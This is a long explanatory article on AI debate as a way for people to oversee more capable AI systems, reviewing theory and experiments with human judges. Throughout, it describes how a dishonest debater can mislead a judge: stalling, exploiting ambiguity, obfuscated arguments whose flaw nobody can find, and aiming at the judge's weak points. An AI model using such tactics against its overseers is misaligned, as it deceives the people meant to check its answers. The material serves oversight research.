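But even a single refutation can be long. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simple model in which the debaters take turns revealing facts. They can't misstate a fact, because the judge could check it and punish them. The judge draws the conclusion that the revealed facts support, but the debate ends after a fixed number of rounds. If the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds, the judge reaches the right answer, because either debater can reveal all the relevant facts alone. If it depends on even one more, the judge's conclusion can be as wrong as possible.

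In an invented example, a bridge is safe only if all 20 of its cables are sound. They are all sound, but the judge starts out giving each cable a 90% chance of being sound, and so gives the bridge a 12% chance of being safe. In a ten-round debate, the honest debater shows that ten cables are sound, while the opponent makes irrelevant points about the paint. The judge now gives the bridge a 35% chance of being safe, and decides that it is unsafe. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other. More skilful debaters would not help, since both are already playing perfectly.

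But the honest debater could win easily if the rules allowed general claims. It would say that all 20 cables are sound and challenge the opponent to name a faulty one, which the opponent could not do. Kovařík and Carey left general claims out of their model to keep it simple, although they consider such claims critical to the success of debate.

General claims also help with questions whose answer can change with every new fact. For example, a light might have 20 switches, each of which reverses its state. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, a judge who knows the position of 19 of them still has no idea whether the light is on. If the judge expects nearly all of them to be down and the debaters keep revealing ones that are up, the judge will swing from one confident answer to the other. The debaters can avoid this by narrowing the dispute. Alice says whether the number of "up"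 switches in each half of the row is odd or even, and Bob says which half she has wrong. They then divide that half the same way, and within five rounds they disagree about a single switch.

A dishonest debater can also stall by raising objections that sound serious but have good answers. In the holiday debate, Bob might bring up passports, then vaccinations, then an airline strike, until the judge runs out of patience. The rule against switching arguments prevents this by making Bob rely on the passport objection alone.

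General claims work less well when the evidence consists of many small pieces. Suppose a true claim has 30 independent observations in its favour, each 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and three against it, each 4 times as likely if the claim is false. Together, they favour the claim by about 3,000 to 1. But if each side can present only three observations, the judge hears evidence that favours the false answer by about 19 to 1. Kovařík and Carey show that with independent evidence, the size of the judge's error depends on how much more evidence one side has left out than the other.

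The honest debater could instead summarise all 30 observations and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues think this works perfectly when considerations combine through a simple operation such as addition, but are unsure about other cases. A judge who can't multiply likelihood ratios would have to take the summary's conclusion on trust.

Kovařík and Carey also suggest a test for failing debates that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If reversing the order of the speakers significantly changes the result, the debate is probably far from reliable. But the test can miss failures. In the bridge example, the judge would reach the same wrong conclusion in either order.

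### When the judge starts from wrong beliefs

One critic of debate imagined a judge from 1800 deciding whether a visitor from 2022 had played the video game Fortnite that day. The visitor would apparently have to explain electricity, computers and the internet, while the opponent could simply deny that these exist.

A defender of debate replied that the opponent has to choose one thing to deny. If it denies electricity, the dispute might narrow to whether two glass rods rubbed with silk repel each other, which the judge can test. The judge never learns how a computer works, but accepts that part of the story because an equally knowledgeable opponent chose to contest electricity instead, and lost. This is an inference from silence, and participants in Block and Parker's experiment did not draw a similar inference in the way theory predicted.

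The critic accepted most of this reply, especially the point that an opponent only has to find a flaw in a false account and doesn't have to explain the true one. But the critic still had one doubt. Suppose today's physics is fundamentally wrong and both debaters know it. The dishonest debater can argue from ideas the judge already accepts, while the honest one has to undermine them. The defender agreed that deception would be an advantage in a short debate. However, an honest debater with enough time could point to one failed prediction after another, so for ideal debaters this is mainly an argument for longer debates.

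More time may not help every judge. A dog, for example, probably couldn't judge a debate about quantum physics, however long it lasted. Irving and colleagues infer from the PSPACE result that once a judge's ability is above some threshold, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve. They do not know whether people are above that threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also reports the idea that debate is useful only when judges meet a minimum standard.

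In an efficient market, competition pushes the price of a lollipop down to the cost of making one more, but the market will still produce too many if people expect to enjoy lollipops three times as much as they really will. In the same way, competition between debaters favours whatever arguments work best on the actual judge, including arguments that exploit the judge's mistakes. Ideal debaters would be even better at finding such arguments, so the objection applies to the ideal game whenever the judge is a real person.

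The strongest form of this objection requires that a judge never prefer a false argument to a correct rebuttal. No human judge could meet that standard, but none has to, because a verdict is informative as long as true answers win more often than false ones. However, debaters can seek out the judge's weak points. Suppose a true explanation has 1,000 steps and the judge would wrongly reject 1% of them if someone attacked them. A dishonest opponent needs only one such step and has ten to choose from. Longer explanations are therefore easier to attack, even if the judge is very reliable on the average step. An honest debater attacking a false argument can likewise pick the flaw that the judge will find easiest to understand.

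In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders did significantly better when arguing for true claims than for false ones, but language models did not. The models were more persuasive overall, which may have shrunk the advantage of truth, or people may find deliberate deception difficult. None of the persuaders faced an opponent, so this is evidence about how hard it is to tell a lie, not how hard it is to refute one. If lying becomes easier as models improve, debate will depend more on how well an opponent can find the flaw and show it to the judge.

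## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

An opponent can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where it goes wrong. In the disputes over city spending and prime numbers, Bob could always point to the figure Alice had falsified. If he knows only that her conclusion is false, he has no specific error to show the judge.

### Debates between people about physics

Researchers at OpenAI met this problem in the second half of 2019, when they tested debate with people in every role. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the experiments in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. One debater defended the right answer to a physics question and the other defended a wrong one, before a judge who knew less physics than either. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful understanding of concepts but little mathematics. One is about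 what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the exchange away from the weak parts of the argument. The team then made the debaters break their arguments into short claims. Each new round narrowed to one disputed claim from the round before, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

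Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, one of them argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg's displacement would increase and water would spill over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't have to make water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make water spill, but there is no increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the challenge. The team responded with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, who doesn't know which claim will be challenged. Researchers can copy an AI system exactly, but for people they devised substitutes, such as replaying the debate from the earlier point.

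Cross-examination can establish what a debater means, but it can't locate a mistake that neither debater can find. Beth Barnes played both sides in a debate about whether water would squirt farther from one of two pipes. Her honest side had a good argument that, without friction, it would squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Her dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster, to argue that one pipe would have higher pressure and so a longer jet. Barnes was fairly sure that the dishonest side's argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake in it.

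A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing anyway. But that judge would have been comparing two large arguments as wholes, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. Barnes and her colleagues thought judging one small claim was more likely to work when the judge doesn't understand the subject.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, reported that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument whose flaw neither debater could find for every physics question they had been studying, and they had no remedy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to this problem among the things debate needs before anyone can rely on it to align very capable AI systems.

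### Why the judge cannot tell the two cases apart

An obfuscated argument contains a flawed step that neither debater can feasibly find, though they know or suspect that the argument is wrong somewhere. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, its conclusion follows only if all of them are true, and one is false. Bob knows on separate grounds that the conclusion is false, but he can say only that her argument contains an error somewhere.

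If all 1,000 steps are true and Bob is the liar, he can say the same thing. Bob will make the objection whether or not the argument is sound, so the objection has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Checking a few steps hardly helps, because every step of the sound argument will pass, and so will 999 of the 1,000 steps in the unsound one. The table shows how much a judge learns from checking randomly chosen steps and finding no error, assuming that an argument for a false conclusion has exactly one false step.

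| Steps checked, all correct | Chance of this if one step is false | Likelihood ratio for the argument | A 30% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 1.001 | 30% |
| 100 | 90% | 1.1 | 32% |
| 500 | 50% | 2 | 46% |
| 900 | 10% | 10 | 81% |

Changing the judge's instructions only changes which debater can cheat. If Bob must name the false step to win, Alice can win with obfuscated arguments. But if he can win just by saying that there must be an error somewhere, he can defeat any long argument, even a sound one.

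The judge could escape this dilemma by learning how good Bob is at finding errors. If Bob would find a false step nine times in ten, his failure to name one favours the argument by 10 to 1. But the honest debater has to convince the judge of Bob's ability, and often can't, because the only grounds for believing in it may be an intuition from seeing many similar problems.

Honest debaters can't always avoid this problem by arguing briefly. An expert may reach an answer quickly with concepts that took years to learn, and a layperson can't check reasoning that depends on them. To satisfy the judge, the expert has to replace each shortcut with steps that anyone can follow. Barnes and Christiano sketched two honest arguments about physics in this way, and each had about 30 claims before it was half written. The two sides' probabilities for the final claims were never further apart than about 100%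 and 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

### A number that nobody can factor

Prime numbers provide an exact example. A prime number has no divisors except 1 and itself, and a quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding a divisor. If *p* is an odd prime, dividing $2^{p-1}$ by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing $2^{90}$ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime. Computers use a refined form of this test on numbers with hundreds of digits. But if a large enough number is the product of two random primes, no known method will find those primes in a reasonable time.

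Alice can exploit the difference between these two tasks. To argue that 91 is prime, she only has to claim that it has no divisor from 2 to 9, because any larger divisor would be paired with a smaller one. She splits this into "none from 2 to 5" and "none from 6 to 9", and Bob attacks the second claim because 7 divides 91. Now suppose they debate a 600-digit number, *N*, that is the product of two secret primes. Bob runs the test and learns that *N* is not prime, so he knows that at least one of Alice's range claims is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could follow her through about 1,000 halvings and find a factor, which nobody can compute. If he guesses, he has to guess right about 1,000 times in a row.

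Bob can also argue that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test never calls a prime number composite. Alice can answer that one of these steps is wrong, though she doesn't know which. Barnes and Christiano don't think her answer would fool a careful judge. Bob could explain that a mistake in a short proof would be much easier to find than a factor of *N*, so the lack of any known mistake supports his proof and not hers. They were more worried about ordinary subjects, where the two arguments look alike.

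Their recipe for building such arguments works on everyday claims too. Suppose Alice wants to show that a safe bridge will collapse this year. She picks something that neither debater knows, such as whether there is clay under the bridge, and makes two claims:

- There is clay under the bridge.
- If there is clay under the bridge, it will collapse this year.

Since the bridge will stand, exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on the clay. The second counts as false only if there is clay and the bridge stands. Bob can't tell which one to attack. Alice defends each claim the same way, using a new unknown fact each time, so the number of claims doubles at every level. After ten levels she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

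Debaters can also miss errors when they have good estimates but no exact knowledge. In the debate about the number of primes below a million, suppose neither debater can count primes exactly in a range longer than about 1,000. Alice overstates the total by 8 and spreads the excess evenly. Bob has to choose between halves at random until he reaches one of the roughly 1,000 short ranges he can count. At most 8 of those ranges contain an error, so he has less than a 1% chance of finding one.

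### Writing out every step

In the protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Alice must write out all 1,000 steps, as in the method for PSPACE problems, but in a form a person could judge. Bob predicts what a person would say about each step and names one for the judge to check.

Bob can find the error because he can examine every step. The judge makes only a fixed number of judgements, however long the argument is, and the honest debater does only a little more work than it would take just to solve the problem. Alice also can't defend her claim that *N* is prime under this rule, because she would have to write out a check of every possible divisor, and no computer could finish the list.

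This works only for questions where the debaters can write out a complete argument that a person could check. A model may have learned shortcuts that nobody can check directly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to the original result, explains that the model's own reasoning may be short while the version that people can check is far too long to produce. If the model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each would take a million steps to justify to a person, the complete argument has a billion steps.

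The debaters could try to save work by writing out only the 1,000 short steps and then expanding the one that Bob disputes, for a total of about a million. But Bob would then have to choose a step without seeing its justification. If Alice has filled her argument with claims that neither of them can evaluate, he again has to guess which step is wrong.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also explores a way for Bob to expose such bluffs. In the debate about *N*, he multiplies two primes he chose and gives the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy confidently denies that the product has a factor in a range that contains one of his primes, Bob reveals that prime and shows that Alice asserts things she doesn't know.

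For this to work, Bob must be able to make puzzles whose answers only he knows, and Alice must be unable to tell them apart from the claims in the real debate. Bob can do this easily with products of primes, but not with some other problems. A cryptographic hash function scrambles data in a way that nobody knows how to reverse, so finding an input that produces a particular kind of output can take an enormous search. Bob can't make a solved example of that puzzle without doing the same search himself. Alice can also avoid the trap by admitting that she doesn't know the answer, and nobody has worked out how much that admission should count against her claims about the original problem.

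Even when Alice writes everything out, some arguments are too sensitive to small errors for the method to work. People disagree about many steps, so in one version of the protocol Alice states how likely a person is to accept a step, and the judge can test her figure by asking several people. Small errors in these figures may add up over a long argument, so the proof covers only questions whose answer changes little when the figures are slightly off. If a survey asks a thousand people a yes-or-no question, one wrong reply barely changes the percentage who said yes, but it always changes whether the number of yeses is odd or even. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of the answer's sensitivity to such errors, so the method would save no judgements on the odd-or-even question.

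### Putting probabilities on the sub-claims

Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to arguments too long to write out, with a protocol called prover-estimator debate. It relieves Bob of having to find the flaw:

1. Alice states her answer and breaks it into sub-claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim to pursue, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
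4. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she has named its direction correctly, and loses in proportion if she has it backwards.

Suppose Alice divides her 1,000-step argument into ten groups, each group into ten smaller ones, and each of those into ten steps. Bob knows that one step is false but not which. He gives each group a 90% chance of being correct, each smaller group a 99% chance, and each step a 99.9% chance. Alice doesn't know where the error is either. If she picks a step and says that Bob's figure is too low, she is right 999 times in 1,000 and gains 0.001 each time. She picks the false step once in 1,000 times and loses 0.999, so on average she gains nothing.

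Bob also has to be consistent, because Alice can collect a reward between rounds if his probability for a claim doesn't match what his probabilities for its parts imply. Later rewards are larger, so if Bob has been lying and has to return to the truth near the end, an honest Alice recovers more than she has lost.

But the same tactic works against honest arguments. If all 1,000 steps are true, a lying Bob can give the same probabilities and insist that exactly one step is false. Alice picks any step, says that his 99.9% is too low, and gains 0.001 every time. The only sign of her honesty is that she never suffers the rare large loss, and it would take about 1,000 debates to notice that. Checking all the steps would take about as much effort.

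Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion holds even if a few of its sub-claims are false. More precisely, an argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. In a chain of 1,000 steps, each step can have a 0.1% chance of being wrong while the conclusion is certainly wrong, so $\rho$ is 1,000. If the argument is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, $\rho$ is only 4. An earlier draft of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the mistake.

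Under the corrected theorem, an honest Alice can win regardless of what Bob does if her argument is stable and she can answer every sub-claim in it. If she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her from profiting on average, even when her argument is obfuscated, and it requires not much more computation than hers. Nobody needs to know in advance whether her argument is stable, because an unstable argument puts Alice at a disadvantage only when she is honest.

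The theorem describes Alice's average reward over a range of questions, and doesn't show that the judge can identify the right side in any particular debate. An average is enough for training, where rewards accumulate over many debates, but it gives no guarantee to someone who reads a single verdict. Bob's successful strategy may also depend on Alice's. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response. Training is harder to stabilise when one side has to keep adapting to the other.

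The proof also doesn't show how to find Bob's strategy in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct it by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has when a debate is needed. They then show that the finished strategy would be small enough to run, but its size grows very quickly with *q*, the number of sub-claims in a round. The formula contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is already about a billion for ten sub-claims. The researchers hope that ordinary training will find good estimates without following the proof, but experiments will have to show whether it does.

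*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol, and Barnes replied that it did not solve the examples from her physics debates. In her view, a judge could always stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, and the difficulty was in accepting sound arguments that look just like obfuscated ones. Under the new protocol, an honest debater whose only argument is unstable still loses.

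### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

Li and colleagues strengthened the guarantee without enlarging the class of questions it covers. If Bob can't win by showing that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in her sub-claims, he picks one of those sub-claims at random for the next round. A person judges the last sub-claim.

In their example of a claim that depends on most of the papers in a field, Bob is more likely to catch a lie when Alice asserts a larger majority. If she says that 66 of 99 papers support the claim when at most 49 do, she has misdescribed at least 17, and Bob has at least a 26% chance of finding a false entry by checking one of the 66 at random.

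| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | Fewest misdescribed if there is no majority | Chance that one random check finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% |

If the rules require a chance of at least one in five, Bob can object to the arguments in the last two rows and win.

Not every sub-claim need matter equally. Li and colleagues use a general rule for choosing what to check, based on what they call fractional block sensitivity. Call a set of sub-claims *B* a flipping set if changing all its answers would change the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight $t_i$, making the total as small as he can while every flipping set has a weight of at least 1:

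$$\rho=\min_{t\ge 0}\sum_i t_i\qquad\text{where}\qquad\sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every flipping set } B$$

He then picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights and catches a lie with probability at least $1/\rho$. For 66 papers out of 99, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and $\rho$ is 66/17, or about 3.9. Prover-estimator debate uses the same stability number.

Now suppose the conclusion also requires that a certain laboratory test is valid. The conclusion fails if that premise alone is false, so the premise gets a weight of 1, and $\rho$ rises to about 4.9. Bob checks the test about 20% of the time and a paper the other 80%. If Alice has lied only about the test, he catches her about 20% of the time. If she has lied only about the papers, he finds a false one in 26% of the debates where he checks a paper, which is also about 20% of all debates, so she gains nothing by moving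 the lie.

Bob needs to know how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, but not which sub-claim is false. If Alice is honest and has a stable argument, she always wins. If her answer is wrong and the debate lasts *d* rounds, she loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. This guarantee holds for each question rather than on average, and the same honest strategy works for Bob whatever Alice does.

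With a $\rho$ of 4 and five rounds, Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie in a single debate. About 3,000 debates on the same question would give him a 95% chance of catching it at least once, and if he never did, the likelihood ratio in favour of Alice's answer would be 20. An exhaustive check would take far more work, because splitting each claim into 99 sub-claims, five levels deep, produces about 9.5 billion small claims.

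These figures treat the person's answers to the final small claims as correct. If the person misjudged 1% of those claims at random, an honest Alice would lose about 30 of the 3,000 debates and a dishonest one might lose only about 33, so 3,000 debates would be too few to distinguish the two reliably.

### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also proved that their method needs close to the fewest possible consultations of human judgement. They count both asking a person and having Bob predict what a person would say as consultations. If every part of an argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, reaching the right verdict at least 90% of the time takes at least $0.8\,\rho^d$ consultations.

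The 1,000-step argument shows why. Suppose Bob and the judge work together and can examine any 100 steps they choose. There must be some step they examine at most 10% of the time, and if the only error is in that step, they will miss it at least 90% of the time. To be right at least 90% of the time, whether the argument is sound or has an error in any one step, they would have to examine at least 800 steps. Better rules for the exchange can't change this, because nothing Alice says reveals where the error is. For the 66 papers, the same bound requires only four checks.

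The bound assumes that Bob can learn about human judgement only by consulting it. With a computer program he could do better, because there are methods that examine a program's code and turn a single error into one that shows up almost everywhere. But Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could examine human judgement in that way. The bound also assumes that Bob has to be ready for an error in any step. If he knows from experience which kinds of step tend to fail, he may go straight to the false one.

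A judge may not need a rival adviser when an argument is stable. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed protocols in which a checker tests a single AI system that has no opponent. The protocols work when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it were wrong, so the checker can examine a random sample. In the paper example, a checker who picked one of the 99 papers at random would have at least a 17% chance of finding a misdescribed one. Chen and colleagues prefer this approach because debate needs two equally able debaters, at least one of them truthful, which may be hard to arrange.

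Their method requires a complete plan of the reasoning at the start, whereas in a debate Alice can decide how to divide a claim when she comes to it. Like Li and colleagues' protocol, it can't efficiently handle a result that depends on every answer. So a rival may add little to a stable argument beyond choosing the sample. A rival can help with an unstable argument by knowing where the error is, but obfuscation hides the error from the rival too.

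### Which arguments are stable enough

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability wherever people reach a conclusion by adding up many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and many legal disputes. They think an argument deserves suspicion if it relies on imprecise human judgements and would collapse if any one of them were wrong. One false step can also ruin a mathematical proof, but a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. A future protocol might require formal proofs for mathematical sub-claims and leave the rest to debate.

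Other claims are unstable and have no formal proof. A single harmful clause makes a contract unsafe to sign, and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. A serious hole in one function makes a whole program insecure. Doubly-efficient debate can deal with such claims if Bob can read the whole document and recognise the bad clause, but not if the harm depends on facts that neither debater can establish.

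Close questions cause trouble even when the evidence is plentiful. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support a claim, an honest Alice who reports a majority will lose, because her conclusion depends on every one of the 50. She would do better to make a less precise statement, such as that between 40 and 60 papers support the claim. For that statement, $\rho$ is 9, so a random check would expose a lie at least one time in nine. Debate may therefore establish that the evidence is roughly balanced, but not which way it leans.

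Debaters can sometimes make an argument more stable by adding to it. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people the same question, or asking it in different words, and taking the majority answer. A programmer can add tests that would each reveal the same bug. Brown-Cohen and Irving argued in 2025, before the definition of stability was corrected, that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence for the final small claims. The judge then has to decide whether the evidence is independent. Several people who share a misconception will give the same wrong answer no matter how often someone asks.

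In her reply to them, Barnes gave two reasons why obfuscation might matter less than she had feared. First, it may be rare in practice. Her recipe for building obfuscated arguments might fail under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know, and the honest debaters in her experiments might have won by using more independent lines of evidence. Second, someone may find a way to show the judge when the debaters understand a subject well enough to notice a flaw. A mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is true, and in such a case Bob's silence would be evidence for the proof, even if the proof was long and fragile.

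She also mentioned a counterexample she credited to Christiano. A model trained on many texts in a foreign language might learn to translate it without ever seeing a translation. It could translate a sentence correctly and still have no argument, stable or not, that a person who doesn't speak the language could follow.

Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, suggested a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and a judge who could not see the proof would have to decide whether it relied on some other theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different valid proof, so checking the mathematics would not settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

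## Whether human judges pick the true side

When a debater finds the flaw in an argument, the judge still has to recognise it. Researchers have tested how often people do this, using questions with known answers.

In the narrowing game that Irving and colleagues proposed, the judge settles only the last small claim. Most experiments with people have instead used free-form debate, in which the judge reads the whole exchange and decides which side made the better case. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues study that format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026), as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

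### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two of the earliest tests in 2022, using QuALITY, a collection of hard questions about long texts. People wrote the arguments and other people judged them. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy. In a one-turn debate, the judge reads two plausible cases but no rebuttal of either.

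Michael and colleagues used the same collection in 2023 and got a better result. Their debaters were skilled and could quote from the story. Arnesen and colleagues note that the judge could also no longer read the story at all, and could now question the debaters. Judges were right 74% of the time with a lone human consultant, and more often with debate. That was a fairly demanding comparison, because a judge could keep questioning the consultant until satisfied, losing only a few points for each turn. An opponent in a debate has every reason to quote the relevant evidence. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of the wrong verdicts in consultancy came from consultants who obscured it.

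Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with copies of GPT-4 Turbo. The debaters argued over questions about science-fiction stories, each writing up to 150 words per round for three rounds. A program marked the quotations that matched the story, and the researchers told the judges to trust only those. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21 after a training period. To keep the answer key out of the selection, they chose judges who agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well.

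These judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. In an earlier study, people who could read the text scored 89% on questions of this difficulty, so the judges did almost as well with debate as they might have by reading the story. If the judges were equally accurate whichever answer was correct, a debate verdict for an answer has a likelihood ratio of about 7 and raises a 30% prior on that answer to 76%. A consultancy verdict has a ratio of about 3.5 and raises the same prior to 60%.

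Judges who could ask the debaters questions did no better than judges who only read the transcript. Khan and colleagues found this surprising because a judge who asks questions can direct the debate to whatever they are unsure about. Judges were, however, more likely to be right when they were more confident. Excluding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

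Khan and colleagues also read the transcripts behind every wrong verdict. In debates, the judge usually erred because the debater defending the right answer made a weak case, often by choosing poor quotations. In consultancies, the judge had usually failed to get the key quotation out of a consultant defending the wrong answer.

### What a hidden text makes easy

These experiments closely resemble the sale of the used bus, where the seller could hide the inspector's certificate but not forge it. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a planned mutiny, and one debater quotes a line in which the captain burns the plotters' letter. The judge understands that line as well as the debater does and only needed to be shown it, which one of the debaters stood to gain by doing. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a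 different story in which its answer was right, and the judge could not tell.

A person supervising a more capable AI system may instead have every relevant fact and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Beth Barnes had both arguments about the water pipes in front of her and couldn't find the mistake in the wrong one. Judges rarely have that difficulty when a story is hidden from them, because the debaters know more than the judge but don't reason any better.

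Hiding the text also lowers the score that debate has to beat. A judge who has not seen the story can do little more than guess, so almost any information from it will help, even two biased selections. Outside the laboratory, judges can often study the question for themselves, and debate is useful only if it improves on what they would have concluded on their own. Before turning to hidden stories, Khan's team spent a few weeks on debates in which an AI judge could see everything the debaters saw. The team could not get these debates to improve on the judge's own answers, but they had not trained any of the models and thought the failure was weak evidence against debate. According to Carro and colleagues, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also found that debate without a hidden text did not consistently beat asking the AI judge directly.

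Some real disputes resemble the debates about a hidden story. An AI system may have read 10,000 pages of company records that an auditor has no time to read, but the auditor can check a quotation from them in a minute. The 88% result is encouraging for such cases. It is much weaker evidence about a dispute over how to interpret a clinical trial that both debaters and the judge have read.

### Judges who already have an opinion

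Judges already hold beliefs on many questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose 68 judges from a pool of 650. Half accepted the scientific mainstream on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. They judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. In debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against the claim, citing sources. In consultancies, one copy acted as a consultant. The judges answered before and after each of the 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

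Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The gains reported in the paper's abstract, 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The gap was large for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. Consultancy raised the sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%, and debate's remaining lead among them could have been due to chance. Prior beliefs therefore seem to have affected responses to a lone adviser more than responses to a debate, although this difference was not statistically significant either.

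The judges answered both before and after the debate, so we can separate its effect from what they already believed. A judge's change of mind is evidence for the new answer if judges abandon wrong answers more often than right ones. The table gives these rates from Rahman and colleagues, with the resulting likelihood ratios.

| Confidence at the start | Debate: wrong answers abandoned | Debate: right answers abandoned | Ratio | Consultancy: wrong answers abandoned | Consultancy: right answers abandoned | Ratio |
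|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 62% | 12% | 5.2 | 54% | 41% | 1.3 |
| 40–70% | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 47% | 36% | 1.3 |
| Above 70% | 33% | 13% | 2.5 | 42% | 27% | 1.6 |

When a judge changed their mind after consultancy, it was very weak evidence that the new answer was right. After a debate, it was moderate evidence, and perhaps good evidence if the judge had been unsure, though the percentages for unsure judges are consistent with a sample of only 30 debates. Sticking with a first answer was weaker evidence. Judges who started out confident kept 87% of their right answers and 67% of their wrong ones, so they were only 1.3 times as likely to keep an answer if it was right.

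The judges were also too sure of themselves. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the result, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. They would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time, which is better than they did after consultancy.

Rahman and colleagues also used claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. On the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debate, about as often as people. When the researchers told it to take on the background and beliefs of one of the human participants, and told the debaters about that person, it was right 78.5% of the time.

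### A newer debater and less familiar subjects

Carro and colleagues also had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate each other about their ten little-known scientific and technical developments, including mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The debaters had no special source to quote, and nobody hid a text from the judges. Each of the 507 participants took part in only one session, so nobody could learn from earlier debates. The researchers picked them so that about half started with a true general belief about the subject and half with a false one.

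Among people who read a debate and then answered the question it was about, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 answers) to 57.6% (53 of 92). Consultancy brought no gain, but the consultancy group started ten points higher, which makes the comparison less clear. The debate group started below chance, so random guessing would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. Its final score isn't clearly better than that.

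However, two other groups in the same experiment also read a debate on the question they had to answer, and gave their verdicts before discussing it with anyone. If we combine the three groups, we can calculate from the percentages that 157 of 324 people were right before the debate and 190 afterwards, a rise from 48% to 59%. That rise is hard to attribute to chance, but it is small. A verdict that is right 59% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which would move a 30% prior to 38%.

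Another group of judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. For example, someone who learned from a debate that supersonic airliners had flown commercially might then be asked about the crash of one in 2000. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as those who answered the debated question, which suggests that they had learned something about the subject. But the sample was too small to show that they did better than chance.

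The hidden story can't account for the whole gap between 88% and 59%. The judges in the earlier experiment had practised for weeks and passed a selection process, while the later judges read one debate each. Verified quotations may also have helped the earlier judges, and Claude Opus 4.5 may be better than GPT-4 Turbo at defending a false statement. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time with human judges.

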